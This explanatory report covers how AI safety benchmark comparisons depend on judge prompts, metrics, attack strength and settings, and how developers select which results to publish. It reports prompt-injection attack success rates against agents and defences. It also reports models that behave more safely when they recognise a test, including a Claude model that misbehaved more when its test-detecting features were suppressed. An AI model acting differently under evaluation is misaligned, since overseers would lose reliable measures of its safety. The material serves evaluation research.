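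Publishers can report both an overall score and the separate scores behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models, gives Anthropic a C+ overall and grades in six areas, ranging from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety. A reader who worries mainly about catastrophic risks would draw a different conclusion from the D+ than from the C+.

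A single combined score works well for tracking successive versions of one model on a fixed set of tests, or for cutting a long list of candidates to a short one. It is also reasonable for summarising several benchmarks of the same behaviour. Reporting the scores separately is better for choosing between the finalists or telling the public how safe a model is. The email company could test models on injections and harmless requests, require a minimum score on each, drop any model that misses either, and use a weighted total only to choose among the rest.

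## Fixing the judge, the metric and the test conditions

The email company has chosen its benchmarks, but it still has to pick the judge, the metric, a rule for failed runs, the attacks and the models' settings. Any of these can change which model comes first. The safest plan is to make these choices before seeing any scores, apply them to every model, and then vary them one at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

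### The judge

Many benchmarks ask a language model whether each response is harmful, and the wording of that question matters. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 prompts. Every prompt defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim check or one overall verdict, and half of each kind cast the judge as a safety expert. Zhang phrased each of these four combinations in three ways.

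| Model | Lowest rate of harmful responses | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The judge received the same responses each time, so these differences come from the judging. Most of the variation came from phrasing alone. The largest gap between three versions of one combination averaged 10.8 points per model, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 prompts.

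The order of the models was more stable than their rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, which means that two prompts typically disagreed on about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. The reversals were mostly among the models in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine prompts and a higher rate under two, and they tied under one. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, at least two prompts disagreed about which of these two models was safer in 83.6% of the samples. That figure overstates the disagreement, because a sample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts disagrees with the rest.

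Comparing rates from different judge prompts is much riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower rate than DeepSeek V3 under every prompt, but DeepSeek looks safer if its 13.3% from one prompt is compared with Claude's 21.9% from another.

The effect of the prompt also depends on the subject of the requests. The rate of harmful responses changed by 39.6 points between prompts for copyright requests, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. Whether a paraphrased song lyric is harmful is open to interpretation. Reporting copyright separately would remove much of the instability from the overall rate.

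Changing the judge model as well lowered the average tau to 0.74. GLM-5 was the harshest of three judges, but it received only the third version of each prompt, which had also produced the highest rates with Claude as the judge. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is right. Using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a judge catches a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, a model whose true unsafe rate is p gets

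measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes on one than on the other. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses from models G and H. It wrongly flags 2% of G's safe responses, which are one-line refusals, and 8% of H's, which explain the danger at length. If G is unsafe 10% of the time and H 6%, the measured rates are 10.8% for G and 12.9% for H, so H looks less safe than G even though it is safer. People have to label a random sample of each model's responses to detect this. Labelling only the responses on which two judges disagree takes less work, but it misses the mistakes that both judges make.

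### The metric

A metric can reward a model that makes no judgements at all. On R-Judge, where models label records of other agents' behaviour, the headline metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of records labelled "unsafe" that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe". F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

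Now take a model that always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In the current version of R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, this constant answer beat five of the 21 real models, and those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57. The model best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, scored 0.702, barely more than the constant answer, because it missed almost half of the unsafe records.

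The score for always answering "unsafe" also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. It would be 0.89 if 80% of them were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were.

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. It is the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe records labelled safe). Always answering "unsafe" scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and so does always answering "safe", whatever the mix of safe and unsafe records. Specificity alone has the opposite weakness to F1, since always answering "safe" earns a perfect score. The choice of metric can greatly change a model's rank. For example, GPT-4.1-nano ranked sixth of 18 models by specificity but fifteenth by balanced accuracy.

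The choice of metric can affect whether a benchmark looks like a capability test. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of only 0.16. Publishing recall and specificity separately therefore makes sense. A company that uses a model to monitor its agents can then decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more unsafe action.

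Attack success also needs a definition. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal was met. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts attacks that divert a web-browsing agent from the user's task, so an agent isn't treated as secure just because it lacked the ability to complete the attacker's task.

### Missing outputs and failed attempts

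Models sometimes return text that the scoring program can't interpret, and there are three simple ways to handle it: leave it out, count it as a failure or count it as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* applied all three to the same 300 InjecAgent cases. The scores below are the percentage of injections resisted:

| Model | Usable outputs | Unusable left out | Unusable counted as failures | Unusable counted as safe |
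|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |

Each rule for counting unusable outputs puts these four models in a different order. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 37 injections and produced 184 unusable outputs. Its score is 37/116 if those outputs are left out, 37/300 if they count as failures and 221/300 if they count as safe. That last score puts it ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash.

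Leaving out unusable outputs affects weak models most, because more capable models tended to produce more usable outputs (a correlation of 0.55). The best rule depends on what the deployed software would do with an unusable output. If it retries, leaving them out is a reasonable approximation. If it stops, the attack does no harm, but the customer gets no answer.

The two extreme rules give a range of scores for each model. If one model's lowest score is above another's highest, as with o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, missing outputs can't explain their ranking. Otherwise, readers also need the share of usable outputs. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports this share next to each attack success rate on InjecAgent.

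A usable output can still be a failed attempt, and this makes incompetent agents look safe. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments from real apps where the next action matters for safety. In one example, the user wants to download a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does neither. These are the results for four of the agents on the 684 cases that a program could score:

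| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM 9B avoided harm in 90.5% of cases, the second-best result of the eight models, but it rarely did so by taking a safe action and ranked fifth by share of safe actions. Claude Opus 4.6 took the fewest unsafe actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took the most safe ones. AutoGLM could become more harmful if its developer made it better at using a phone. Tang and colleagues found that the share of "neither" results, in which a model takes neither a safe nor an unsafe action, tracked general skill with phones and rose when they removed the screen images, so it behaves more like a measure of capability than of safety.

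How a benchmark scores failures doesn't always change the ranking of models. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when the agent had a clear and safe way to do the task. When the researchers reclassified all 233 such refusals as safe, the ranking of 13 models barely changed (Spearman's rho was 0.995). Recounting the results under a second rule takes little work and shows whether the ranking depends on the rule.

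### Fixed and adapted attacks

A fixed attack gives every model the same test, and anybody can repeat it, but real attackers adapt. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described injection tests on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

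That experiment covered one model, so it shows that a fixed attack can greatly understate the danger but not that it puts models in the wrong order. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide evidence on order, though for defences rather than models. They tested ten defences against AgentDojo's fixed attack and against attacks that a language model revised automatically after seeing which ones had worked. Four of the defences had these attack success rates when they protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model:

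| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard fell from first to third. But with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent's model, it stayed ahead of DRIFT under both kinds of attack (0.0% and 4.6%, compared with 3.9% and 9.0%), so the reversal doesn't hold for every model. Some defences held up better in general, especially those that limit what an agent may do rather than try to spot suspicious text.

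Fixed attacks can also become too weak to show which systems or defences are safer. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested on that model looked nearly perfect. If an attack almost never succeeds against any of the systems being compared, evaluators should try a stronger one before concluding that the systems are equally safe.

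Adapted attacks are harder to compare fairly because each system faces different text, so the tester has to hold the attacker's effort constant instead. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds of revision for each target. A tester who spent a week on one model and an hour on another would mostly be measuring the difference in effort. Even with equal effort, the result is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. In a few cases, the adapted attacks did worse than the fixed one, partly because Ma and colleagues required them to differ from all the starting attacks. A cautious tester would run both fixed and adapted attacks and report the higher success rate.

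The user's request also affects the result. Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, but 87.5% of the time when the user let the material the agent read determine the action, as with "do everything on my to-do list". The email company should include requests like "deal with today's messages" in its tests if its employees will make them.

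A defence that lowers the attack success rate may also lower the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced this share from 70.2% to 45.6%. Testers should measure it without any attack, using the same defence and settings.

### The model's settings

A model's name doesn't fully describe what was tested, so the tester should also record the exact version, the system prompt, the tools, any safeguards around the model and how much it reasons before answering. A model with no tool for sending messages can't leak anything by email, so giving one model more tools than another changes which risks the test can reveal.

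In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) connected coding agents to a simulated robot arm and gave them 36 tasks that could end badly, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72.2% of cases at low reasoning effort, 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high. GPT-6.1 Terra's rate was 80.0%, so Astra looks safer than Terra at low and medium effort but less safe at high.

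That reversal could be chance, because there are so few tasks. Astra's lead over Terra at low effort is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 10 points. The rise from low to high effort is less likely to be chance, since it is more than two and a half standard errors. No model refused a task at any setting, so the lower rate at low effort reflects failed attempts rather than caution.

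Testers can't always give every model the same settings, because "high effort" on one developer's model has no exact equivalent on another's. They can run each model at the setting the buyer would use, or run it at several settings and report the range of scores.

Safeguards can affect test results more than the choice of model does. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with one called Progent. Testing model A with a filter and model B without one compares two products and provides little information about the models. If the email company will use its own filter, it should test both models behind it. A separate test without the filter would show how much protection remains if an attack gets past it.

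### The number of attempts

Because a model's answers vary between runs, the number of attempts can affect its score. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can handle ordinary requests without causing harm, gives an agent five attempts at each task and counts the task as safe only if all five are. If a model has the same chance q of failing on every attempt, it passes a task with probability (1 − q)⁵, so a model that is safe on 92% of attempts at every task would pass only 66% of tasks. A model that is always safe on 90% of tasks and never safe on the rest would pass 90%, and so would score higher despite being safe less often on average.

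CAISI found a similar effect when it repeated attacks. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt at every goal had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The success rate per attempt must therefore have been much lower for some goals than for others. An attacker can send the email company the same message 25 times for almost nothing, so for injections the success rate after many attempts is more relevant than the rate after one. For a rare mistake in ordinary work, the average rate per attempt better predicts the number of failures.

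### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. It measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

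Test recognition matters most when comparing old and new versions of a model. Suppose that two versions both respond safely to 80% of requests in real use and to 95% of requests they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 40% of a benchmark's items as tests and the new one recognises 80%, they score 86% and 92%. The developer could report a six-point gain even though the new version is no safer in real use.

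The study measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results on how much recognition changes behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning aloud about being tested had little effect on open models' benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on FORTRESS.

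One result suggests that recognising a test could sometimes lower a model's safety score. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B, a small open model, complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of following instructions than when it described a test of safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) sensibly warns of the opposite effect, that benchmark scores become "optimistic upper bounds" when models recognise tests.

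There is some evidence that models' ability to recognise tests affects comparisons between versions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, which moved its results towards those of the older Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's apparent improvement may therefore have depended on recognising the test, although suppressing the features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

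Outsiders usually can't alter a model's internal features, but they can rewrite some items to resemble real use and see whether the gap between two models' scores changes. For example, they can place a prompt injection in a copy of a real customer's email thread. The item response checks for altered answers can also help them decide where to look.

### Choices to fix before a comparison

The company can do the first four checks in this table without rerunning the models if it saves every output and a record of the agent's actions.

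| Choice | Likely effect on the order | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt and judge model | Swaps models with similar rates, especially on ambiguous topics such as copyright | Rescore the responses with another prompt and another judge; have people label a sample from each model |
| Metric | Can put a model that always gives one answer above models that do the task | Score "always safe" and "always unsafe" as if they were models |
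| Unusable outputs | Moves models that often produce them up or down | Count them all as safe, then all as failures |
| Failed attempts | Raises incompetent agents | Count safe actions separately from cases where the agent did nothing useful |
| Strength of the attacks | Can reverse the order, or hide differences when nearly every attack fails | Add attacks adapted to each system, with equal effort |
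| Version and reasoning effort | Can change a model's rate by more than the gap to its rivals | Repeat the test at each setting that users might choose |
| System prompt, tools and safeguards | Can outweigh the differences between models | Use the same setup for every model, then remove the safeguards |
| Number of attempts | Separates models that fail occasionally everywhere from models that always fail on a few items | Repeat every item; report the average and the share of items with no failure |
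| How much the items look like a test | May favour models that recognise tests, though the effect can run the other way | Rewrite some items to resemble real use and compare the gaps |

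## Deciding which results to publish

A developer has to decide which of a new model's scores to put in the model report and the launch announcement. If it chooses them after seeing the results, the published scores can give a misleading overall picture even when each one is accurate. This is called selective reporting, and it misleads readers most when benchmarks disagree.

### How much a developer can gain by selecting

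Suppose that five models are equally safe and that somebody runs all five on eight benchmarks. Each model has a one in five chance of coming first on any given benchmark. If the benchmarks are unrelated, a model misses first place on all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so

probability of at least one first place = 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%.

If all eight benchmarks rank the models in the same order, a model comes first on all of them or on none, and the probability that it comes first is only 20%.

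In both cases a model gets 1.6 first places on average (eight divided by five), but disagreement between benchmarks spreads the first places over more models. With unrelated benchmarks, an average of 4.2 of the five developers can truthfully tell the email company that their model came first on a safety benchmark.

The calculation assumes that there are no ties and that the developer sees all eight results before choosing which to announce. It also assumes that the models are equally safe, but a less safe model can benefit too. A model with only a 10% chance of coming first on each benchmark still has a 57% chance of coming first on at least one of the eight.

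Real benchmarks usually agree in part. To see what that changes, suppose there is one common ranking of the models, and each benchmark reproduces it with probability c and otherwise gives an unrelated ranking. Two benchmarks match only if both reproduce the common ranking, so their average rank correlation is c². The probability that a model comes first at least once is then

1 − 0.2 × [0.8(1 − c)]⁸ − 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2c)⁸.

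The first term subtracted is for a model that leads the common ranking, and the second is for one that doesn't.

| Average rank correlation between benchmarks | Chance of at least one first place in eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |

Other patterns of correlation would give somewhat different numbers. The weak correlations between agent benchmarks in the 18-model study belong near the top of this table. Negative correlations help a selective developer even more. A model has a 36% chance of ranking first on at least one of two unrelated benchmarks, and a 40% chance if the two rank the models in opposite orders. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard come close to ranking models in opposite orders, so developers can advertise HarmBench results for a strict model and OR-Bench-Hard results for a permissive one.

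Selection also makes a first place much weaker evidence that a model is safer. Suppose a safer model has a 50% chance of coming first on any benchmark, while a model that is only as safe as its four competitors has a 20% chance. On a benchmark named in advance, the safer model is 2.5 times as likely to come first. If the developer can pick from eight unrelated benchmarks after seeing the results, the safer model will almost certainly have come first on at least one, but the other model will have done so 83% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2.

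A developer can make its model look better by choosing which results to publish, even if the model never ranks first. If it publishes only the best three of eight scores, an average model will appear to be 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 82% of models. (This assumes unrelated benchmarks and scores that follow a bell curve. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r, multiply the 0.92 by √(1 − r).) Publishing only the most flattering result from several judge prompts or reasoning settings has the same effect as selecting among benchmarks.

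### What developers publish

Developers differ widely in the benchmarks they present to the public. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 prominent developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. The study covered press releases and company blogs but not model reports. Of the 231 benchmarks found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

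None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety. Readers of these announcements would have to look in the model reports for results on, for example, prompt injection or social bias.

Developers who highlight the same benchmark may describe it differently. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, while others called it a test of reasoning or of agents. Developers had also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models.

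Some of this variety has innocent explanations. The releases included models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from chatbots. A developer may also create a benchmark because nobody else has tested the behaviour.

For safety results, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, looked at technical reports and model cards as well as blog posts. They took the 50 highest-ranked entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and checked what each developer had published about safety:

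| What the developer published | Releases |
|---|---|
| No quantitative safety results | 13 |
| Some quantitative safety results | 16 |
| Results on at least one openly available safety dataset | 13 |
| Results on undisclosed proprietary data | 11 |
| Results on proprietary data only | 3 |

The last three rows are overlapping subsets of the 16. The 13 releases without safety results included the top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose launch post mentioned safety measures but gave no numbers.

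Developers used only 14 open safety datasets in total, although Röttger and colleagues found 144 in their wider review. Six of the 14 appeared in only one release each. TruthfulQA was the most common, with eight releases, followed by BBQ with six. Two models could therefore both be released with safety results but share no benchmark.

These counts are more than two years old, and some developers have since published far more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes safety testing by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 includes studies of risks from agents. But safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half of the 100 model reports it examined, while technical topics appeared in more than 90%.

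### Whether developers withhold bad results

A missing score can mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and found a fault in it, or disliked the result. The counts above don't show which. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) found that recent model reports from some of the largest developers gave very little information on why the developers had chosen their benchmarks or whether they had run others.

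Interviews provide some evidence about motives. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that bias was "something we downplay" because of the political climate. Another said that companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. However, the interviewee who mentioned bias also said that developers run many evaluations only if they help to sell a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator, so many results may be missing because the evaluations were never run.

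The same study scored 186 developer reports for how much detail they gave on seven social impacts, including bias and privacy. Some developers gave less detail over time. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations thoroughly for its models up to Llama 2, but only mentioned them vaguely for its latest release in the study.

This evidence suggests that concern for reputation influences which topics developers cover. However, the interviewees were anonymous and spoke about whole topics. Neither the interviews nor the report scores identify a specific safety result that a developer withheld.

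### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection concerns models' general quality, not their safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores and publishes a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model there under anonymous labels. LMArena published scores only for versions that developers released.

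Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on an additional leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

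Picking the highest-scoring version raises the published score in two ways. The winner is probably better than the others at pleasing voters, and it was probably also lucky in its votes. If all the versions are equally good, only luck remains, and the expected gain is

gain from luck = standard error of one score × expected maximum of N random draws,

where the draws come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 20 points above its true level.

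Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

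LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the simulation because the researchers chose its spread of scores arbitrarily instead of estimating it from Arena data. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It also denies favouring large companies. Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine of them in 2025. LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model.

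LMArena has the better argument about the lasting effect of luck. New votes correct a lucky score, and on the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 11 points means winning only 51.6% of votes. LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the highest score is exploiting the variation between identical copies.

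New votes also don't reveal how the unreleased versions scored. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first public reply for not addressing this. He argued that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of information about how well they build models. It is useful to know, for example, whether a company needed 27 attempts to produce one high score.

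Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. The later votes help correct for luck in the earlier testing. But developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

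The same arithmetic applies when a developer picks the safest of several candidate models. Suppose ten candidates would each respond safely to 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and the developer tests each one on its own random sample of 440 requests. The standard error of each score is 1.4 percentage points, so the best candidate will score about 92% by luck. Choosing the candidate with the highest score is still sensible, but the developer should then test it on new requests and publish that result.

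### Accurate scores can still be selective

Selection is a different fault from misreporting, which means publishing a score that the model didn't achieve. Epoch AI checked for misreporting on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test GPQA. It compared the published score of one leading model from each of eight developers with its own result. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

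The check could have missed a small exaggeration, because a published score had to differ from Epoch's by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. On average, the seven self-reported scores were 1.1 points above Epoch's, which is about one standard error. (Mistral had published no GPQA score for the eighth model, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.)

A developer can report a score accurately and still leave out other results. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before release, yet the GPQA score it reported for Llama 4 Maverick was consistent with Epoch's. Outsiders can detect misreporting by rerunning published tests, but they need a record of what the developer ran to find results it left out.

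GPQA is also a popular multiple-choice test, so it is relatively easy to repeat. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison and found less agreement. It compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in prompts, settings and scoring can produce such gaps without any dishonesty. These differences can have large effects on safety benchmarks for agents, so Epoch's finding is weak evidence about those benchmarks.

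### Four rules for choosing what to publish

A developer that wants to avoid selective reporting could adopt one or more of four rules. Under any of them, it has to deal with hazardous information, models trained on published tests, weak or saturated benchmarks, and cost.

| Rule | Hazardous detail | Training on the tests | Weak or saturated benchmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything run | Some results need a summary without details | Little added risk if the items stay private | Readers receive many uninformative scores | More writing, little extra testing |
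| Fix the list before testing | The list itself can stay confidential until release | Little added risk if the list stays private until testing | The developer may be stuck with a bad choice | Planning time |
| Keep a stable core and explain changes | Same as for any published score | Highest risk, since the tests are known years ahead | The core needs regular replacements | Repeated runs, plus an overlap when a test changes |
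| Let an outsider choose | The outsider needs secure access | Lowest risk if the outsider keeps the items secret | The outsider can replace them, but may also choose badly | Highest |

**Publishing everything** lets readers see how many chances a model had to come first. If it came first on only one of eight benchmarks in a comparison of five models, readers who see all eight results can work out that this is below the 1.6 first places expected of an average model. The developer has to define "everything", because it may test hundreds of intermediate versions during training. A workable definition is every safety benchmark started on the released model or on another candidate for release. This includes unfinished runs, because otherwise a developer could stop a test that was going badly and leave it out.

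The rule does not cover tests that the developer never ran. A company that suspects its model over-refuses can skip OR-Bench. A long list of scores can also make a model seem safe without helping anyone judge whether it is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that disclosure rules should therefore aim at substantive safety outcomes instead of long lists of metrics. One remedy is to put the most relevant scores in the main text and the rest in an appendix, with a note on any benchmark the developer considers faulty.

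Hazardous results are an exception, but usually a narrow one. An attacker learns very little from an overall attack success rate, but could learn a lot from a table showing which jailbreak works on which topic. The developer can publish the overall rate and share the table only with a trusted evaluator. If it can't publish even the rate, it can still say how many benchmarks it ran and how many results it left out. Reporting these counts takes almost no effort and lets readers estimate how much room the developer had to select favorable results.

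**Evaluators should fix the list of benchmarks before testing.** Researchers call this preregistration. Medicine adopted it because drug developers had reasons to hide results showing that a drug didn't work or had side effects. Regulators in most countries now require the plan for a clinical trial before it starts. Carro and colleagues propose something similar for AI, in which the evaluator records the goals, design and project plan before testing, then documents and justifies any later changes. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also has evaluators choose benchmarks before testing.

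*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how strict a plan can be. After a pilot on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations, scoring rules and exclusions on March 25, 2026. They also defined which future models would qualify, then ran the plan on the six qualifying models that came out later. They couldn't have chosen their settings to suit the results, because those models didn't exist when the researchers registered the plan.

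A developer, however, can test an early version of its own model privately and then register the benchmarks on which that version did well. It should therefore commit to a list of benchmarks before it has anything to test, for instance by publishing the list for its next model in the report on the current one. If the list has to stay secret, the developer can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anybody alters the text. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal, describes a tool for commitments of this kind. But a developer could register hashes of ten different lists and later reveal the most flattering one, so a public register would have to show how many lists each developer had filed.

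Preregistering a benchmark doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes this point about predictive models. If a registered benchmark turns out to have faulty scoring, the developer should publish the result, explain the fault and label any replacement as a later addition.

A developer can run the same few core benchmarks on every release and explain every addition and removal. Readers can then compare the developer's models over time, and they will notice if a topic disappears, as happened with Meta's bias results. Repeating the benchmarks takes little extra work because the software is already in place.

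The main drawback is that developers know years in advance which tests will count, and may train on similar material. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Chatbot Arena itself. But safety benchmarks are often fixed sets with language-model judges too, so the experiment is relevant to them. Keeping some test items private and replacing them regularly would reduce the problem.

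Developers also tend to keep using core benchmarks after they stop being useful. In July 2025, a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, found that published research contradicted about 29% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues counted came after that review. It would help to decide in advance when to drop a benchmark, for example when the leading models' scores differ by less than the sampling error. The developer can then run the old and new tests together for one release, so that readers can see whether switching tests improved the model's apparent position.

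**An outside evaluator can choose which results to publish.** It has less reason than the developer to flatter the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, designs and runs its own tests, including some before release, and can keep dangerous test items confidential. Few organisations can do this work because it requires expert staff and access to unreleased models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on the best-known models, mostly from the United States and China, and a small developer may find nobody willing to test its model.

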